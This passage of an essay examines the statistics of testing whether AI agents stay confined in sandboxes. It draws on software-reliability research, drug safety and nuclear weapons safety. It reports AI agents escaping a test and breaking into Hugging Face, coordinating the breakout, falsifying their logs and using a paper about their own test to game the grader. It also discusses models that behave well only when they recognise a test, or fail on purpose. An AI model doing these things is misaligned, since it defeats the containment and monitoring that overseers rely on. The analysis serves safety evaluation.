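| Below 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 600 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 60,000 |
| Below 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.7 million | 6 million |

Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that did not occur in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who compile such trials, advises them to check how many patients took part, for how long, and how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects. Thoroughness is at least as important for AI. OpenAI took nine days to discover that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and until then it might have counted those runs as clean.

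The rule gives an upper limit, not an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, which covers drug safety, warns that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. Similarly, a sandbox that nothing could leave would still have a limit of 1 in 100 after 300 runs, and more runs would lower that limit even if the sandbox stayed the same.

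A large developer could probably do 30,000 runs, since OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the test that led to the July attack. But a rate of 1 in 10,000 may not be low enough. At that rate, a model that performs a million tasks a day would escape about 100 times a day. Developers might recover from 100 small breakouts but not from a single theft of a dangerous model's weights.

The runs also have to be independent, which the July runs were not. Once some agents found a way out, they told others through the message board. Even agents that cannot communicate may share a prompt, a sandbox and weights, so they tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose 30,000 runs come in groups of 100 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group. The standard correction for grouped samples makes them equivalent to about 2,750 independent runs, which support a rate of only about 1 in 900.

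### The limits of reliability testing

Software engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) considers the common requirement that each critical airliner system have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even if a system just met this standard, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft using it would have about a 10 percent chance of such a failure over 30 years.

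They asked how long a program would have to run without failing before anyone could believe it was that reliable. For an observer who starts with no opinion, the chance that a program that has run cleanly for a time t₀ will run cleanly for a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore 50 percent. The observer would need a billion clean hours, or about 114,000 years, to have the same confidence in a billion more. Running a thousand copies at once would reduce this to 114 years. The same formula applies to runs of an AI agent. After 30,000 clean runs, the chance that the next million will all be clean is about 3 percent.

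An observer who already had good reason to trust the program would need less testing. Littlewood and Strigini considered whether such trust could come from the way engineers learn by finding and fixing faults. In one military command system, the average time between failures had reached 289 units after 40 failures and 1,054 after 130. That improvement of less than four times took almost twelve times as much testing. Engineers fix the faults that appear most often first, and the rest may appear very rarely. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so engineers need a long run without failures afterward to regain their earlier level of trust in the program.

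Another possible source is a developer's past success. If a method has worked all n times it was tried, an observer who started with no opinion should expect it to work next time with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). A company that had confined ten models without an escape would have about a 92 percent chance of confining the eleventh. This assumes that the eleventh is no harder to confine than the first ten, which Littlewood and Strigini considered optimistic even for ordinary software.

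Mathematical proof has a different weakness. It shows that a formal description of a program has some property, but the description may leave out something that matters in the real world. For example, engineers can prove that a filter blocks every address on a list, but the list may be missing an address. Combining these kinds of evidence allows stronger claims, but in 1993 the result still fell far short of what airliners needed.

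Computers have become much faster since 1993, so engineers can now simulate far more hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed that this had helped. The remaining doubt is about the equipment that runs the test and the software that judges the results, because a million simulated hours prove little if the simulation is wrong. Littlewood and Strigini also objected to people who cited them for a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and the evidence engineers can collect about it, so a developer might show much more about a simple upload cap than about a whole data centre.

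### Why AI trials may carry over badly

The first difficulty is that the confined AI keeps getting more capable. In Palisade's replication test, Claude models went from 2 successes in 36 runs to 29 within nine months. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulation, attacks on targets outside the task became almost five times as common from one OpenAI model to the next. These figures do not measure how often a model would escape. But if the escape rate rose by the same factors, an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 on the old model's escape rate would become about 1 in 700 for the new model using the Palisade increase, or 1 in 2,200 using the Institute's.

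Christiano's gradualism suggests testing again after each small improvement. That would help, but each new model would need its own 30,000 runs, and a company racing its competitors might not wait for them. A comment on *Irretrievability* adds that there may be several critical tries, because AI systems will help build their successors and each generation could go wrong. If two independent tries each had a one in three chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure would be five in nine.

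A model may also recognise that it is in a test, and could then behave well there and differently outside it. The same comment points out that rockets and cars cannot tell when they are being tested, so engineers can put a dummy in an astronaut's seat and expect the rocket to fly the same way. The comment includes no measurements, but some models in the Institute's earlier replication tests refused to continue after noticing that they were in a simulation.

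If a model recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well in those, only 3,000 of 30,000 clean runs are evidence of how it behaves in real use, and the upper limit on its rate of misbehaviour rises to 1 in 1,000. If it recognises every test, none of the runs are evidence of this. But a model that recognises a test may still misbehave. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had recognised that they were in a test, and they attacked in order to pass it.

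Developers can partly avoid the problem by instructing a model to break out, as Palisade did when it told agents to attack other machines. The test then measures whether the model can escape, and the result depends less on whether it would try unprompted. The model may still fail on purpose to make the sandbox seem more secure than it is.

Developers can make a test more realistic, but the most realistic test uses a real network, so a model that escapes during the test has really escaped. The July attack began this way. The first critical try could therefore happen during a safety test. It is safer to put the sandbox inside a second, stronger one with a simulated internet. But the developer learns less if the model notices the simulation, and the arrangement does not protect anyone if the outer sandbox fails too.

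Publishing what went wrong creates another difficulty, because developers may end up training later models on the reports. A new model may have learned from every published account of an escape, and these could teach it which weaknesses to look for, how investigators caught earlier agents, and what a test looks like. In July the agents had read the paper describing their own test and used it to guess how a grader would judge them.

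Training text can also affect whether a model tries to escape, as it did when researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents about its own retraining. They wrote those documents for the experiment, so the result does not show that an ordinary incident report would have a similar effect.

Developers could remove incident reports from training data or share the sensitive parts only with other developers and with governments. Removal would be incomplete because people quote and discuss the reports elsewhere, and an agent with internet access could still look them up. If each AI company kept its breakouts secret, the others would have to make the same mistakes to learn from them. Littlewood and Strigini complained that the software industry had spent twenty years failing to document which safety methods worked, and they wanted ways to counter the commercial incentive for secrecy.

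### What developers can do that prisons cannot

A developer can save an AI agent's run at any step and restart it from there with one thing changed, which comes close to replaying an escape under different conditions. This can't be done with a human prisoner. Rounding differences on large computer systems can make an exact repeat harder, but running the same step a hundred times would still show how often the agent made the same choice. Investigators could have used this method to learn whether the July agents would have attacked if their tasks had been solvable. METR did not get to run the research model, so it had to infer the answer from transcripts.

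Developers can also record every word a model produces and every command it runs, whereas the officers at Clinton missed 85 nights of tunnelling. But the July records were of limited use because agents had falsified some of them and there was too much text for people to read. A separate machine that the agent cannot reach could keep a more trustworthy log. People would still need other software to read it, and that software might miss the few lines that mattered.

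The greatest advantage of testing is the number of trials. Category A prisoners escape too rarely to show any pattern, and zoo drills usually begin with the animal already loose, so they don't test the enclosure. A developer can run thousands of escape trials in a day and deliberately weaken the defences to produce more failures. For example, it could switch off the outer network filter and count how often the agent gets past the sandbox.

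Testing two layers separately seems to avoid the need for 30,000 runs. The developer can show that each layer fails less than once in 100 attempts with about 300 clean runs per layer. If the layers fail independently, the chance that both fail is below 1 in 10,000, so about 600 runs are enough.

Littlewood and Strigini explain why this reasoning is risky. In several experiments, teams separately wrote different versions of the same program, and the versions failed together more often than chance would predict, because some inputs are hard for every version. Similarly, an unusually skilful attack may defeat every layer of a defence. Suppose 1 percent of attempts are skilful enough to beat each layer nine times in ten, while the rest beat it once in a thousand. Each layer then fails in about 1 percent of all attempts, as before, but both fail together about once in 120 attempts rather than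 once in 10,000. The developer has to test the layers together to discover this.

### Fields that cannot wait for the final failure

The United States could not wait for a nuclear weapon to go off by accident in a city to find out whether its safety devices worked. Since 1968 its weapon designers have had to keep the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion below one in a billion over a weapon's life in normal conditions, and below one in a million in an accident such as a plane crash. They could not verify these limits by crashing bombs, because that would take millions of crashes.

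Nuclear weapons designers learned partly from near misses. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell from it. One went through most of the steps needed to explode, and a government weapons engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a nuclear explosion. Designers also test components, for example by burning, crushing and dropping them.

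For the rest, engineers rely on physics. A modern American nuclear bomb has a "strong link", a switch that stays open unless it receives a particular coded signal, and a "weak link", a part without which the bomb cannot fire. A fire hot enough to damage the strong link will already have destroyed the weak one. Engineers can establish this without detonating a bomb, by heating the two parts and understanding their materials.

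AI developers have plenty of near misses and can test components more cheaply than weapons designers can, but they are much less able to reason from first principles. A part that survives a very hot fire will usually survive a cooler one, so engineers can test it at temperatures above those they expect and leave a safety margin. Software has no such continuity, and changing one character of an input may produce a completely different result. Unlike a fire, an AI may also look for a way around the safeguards. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says that engineers who have succeeded on a first try had a solid theory of what they were building, and that AI researchers have no such theory of their models' minds.

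Engineers can analyze some parts of confinement as they would the weak link, by working out what is physically possible without predicting what the model will think of. Examples include an upload cap built into simple hardware and a test machine with no outside connection. This supports Littlewood and Strigini's advice to put safety functions in separate, simple systems. Engineers still have to account for the people who can change the cap or carry a disk out of the building.

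British guidelines for nuclear power plants in the early 1990s told engineers never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed better protection also had to have separate safety mechanisms. The equivalent for AI would be to stop relying on any one sandbox and to limit what an escaped model could do. The long comment on *Irretrievability* similarly suggests that realistic tests can provide some experience before a critical try, and that layers of monitoring can make a failure on that try less serious.

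Even the nuclear industry struggles to limit its safety requirements to what it can prove. According to Littlewood and Strigini, by 2011 a proposed British reactor needed a protection system that failed no more than once in a billion times it was needed, a requirement a hundred times stricter than the one for Sizewell B twenty years before. They did not think engineers' ability to check such claims had improved to match.

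Aviation regulators had dealt with the gap by requiring extreme reliability but certifying software on the basis of good practice, which could not demonstrate that reliability. Littlewood and Strigini preferred to admit the gap. Society could then refuse to use such a system, or openly accept a higher risk as a political decision. A developer that detected no escapes in 30,000 independent runs of one model could honestly claim an escape rate below 1 in 10,000 for that model under the tested conditions, assuming its monitors missed nothing. Whether that rate is low enough depends on what the model could do after escaping, and the people who would bear the consequences have at least as much stake in the answer as the developer does.
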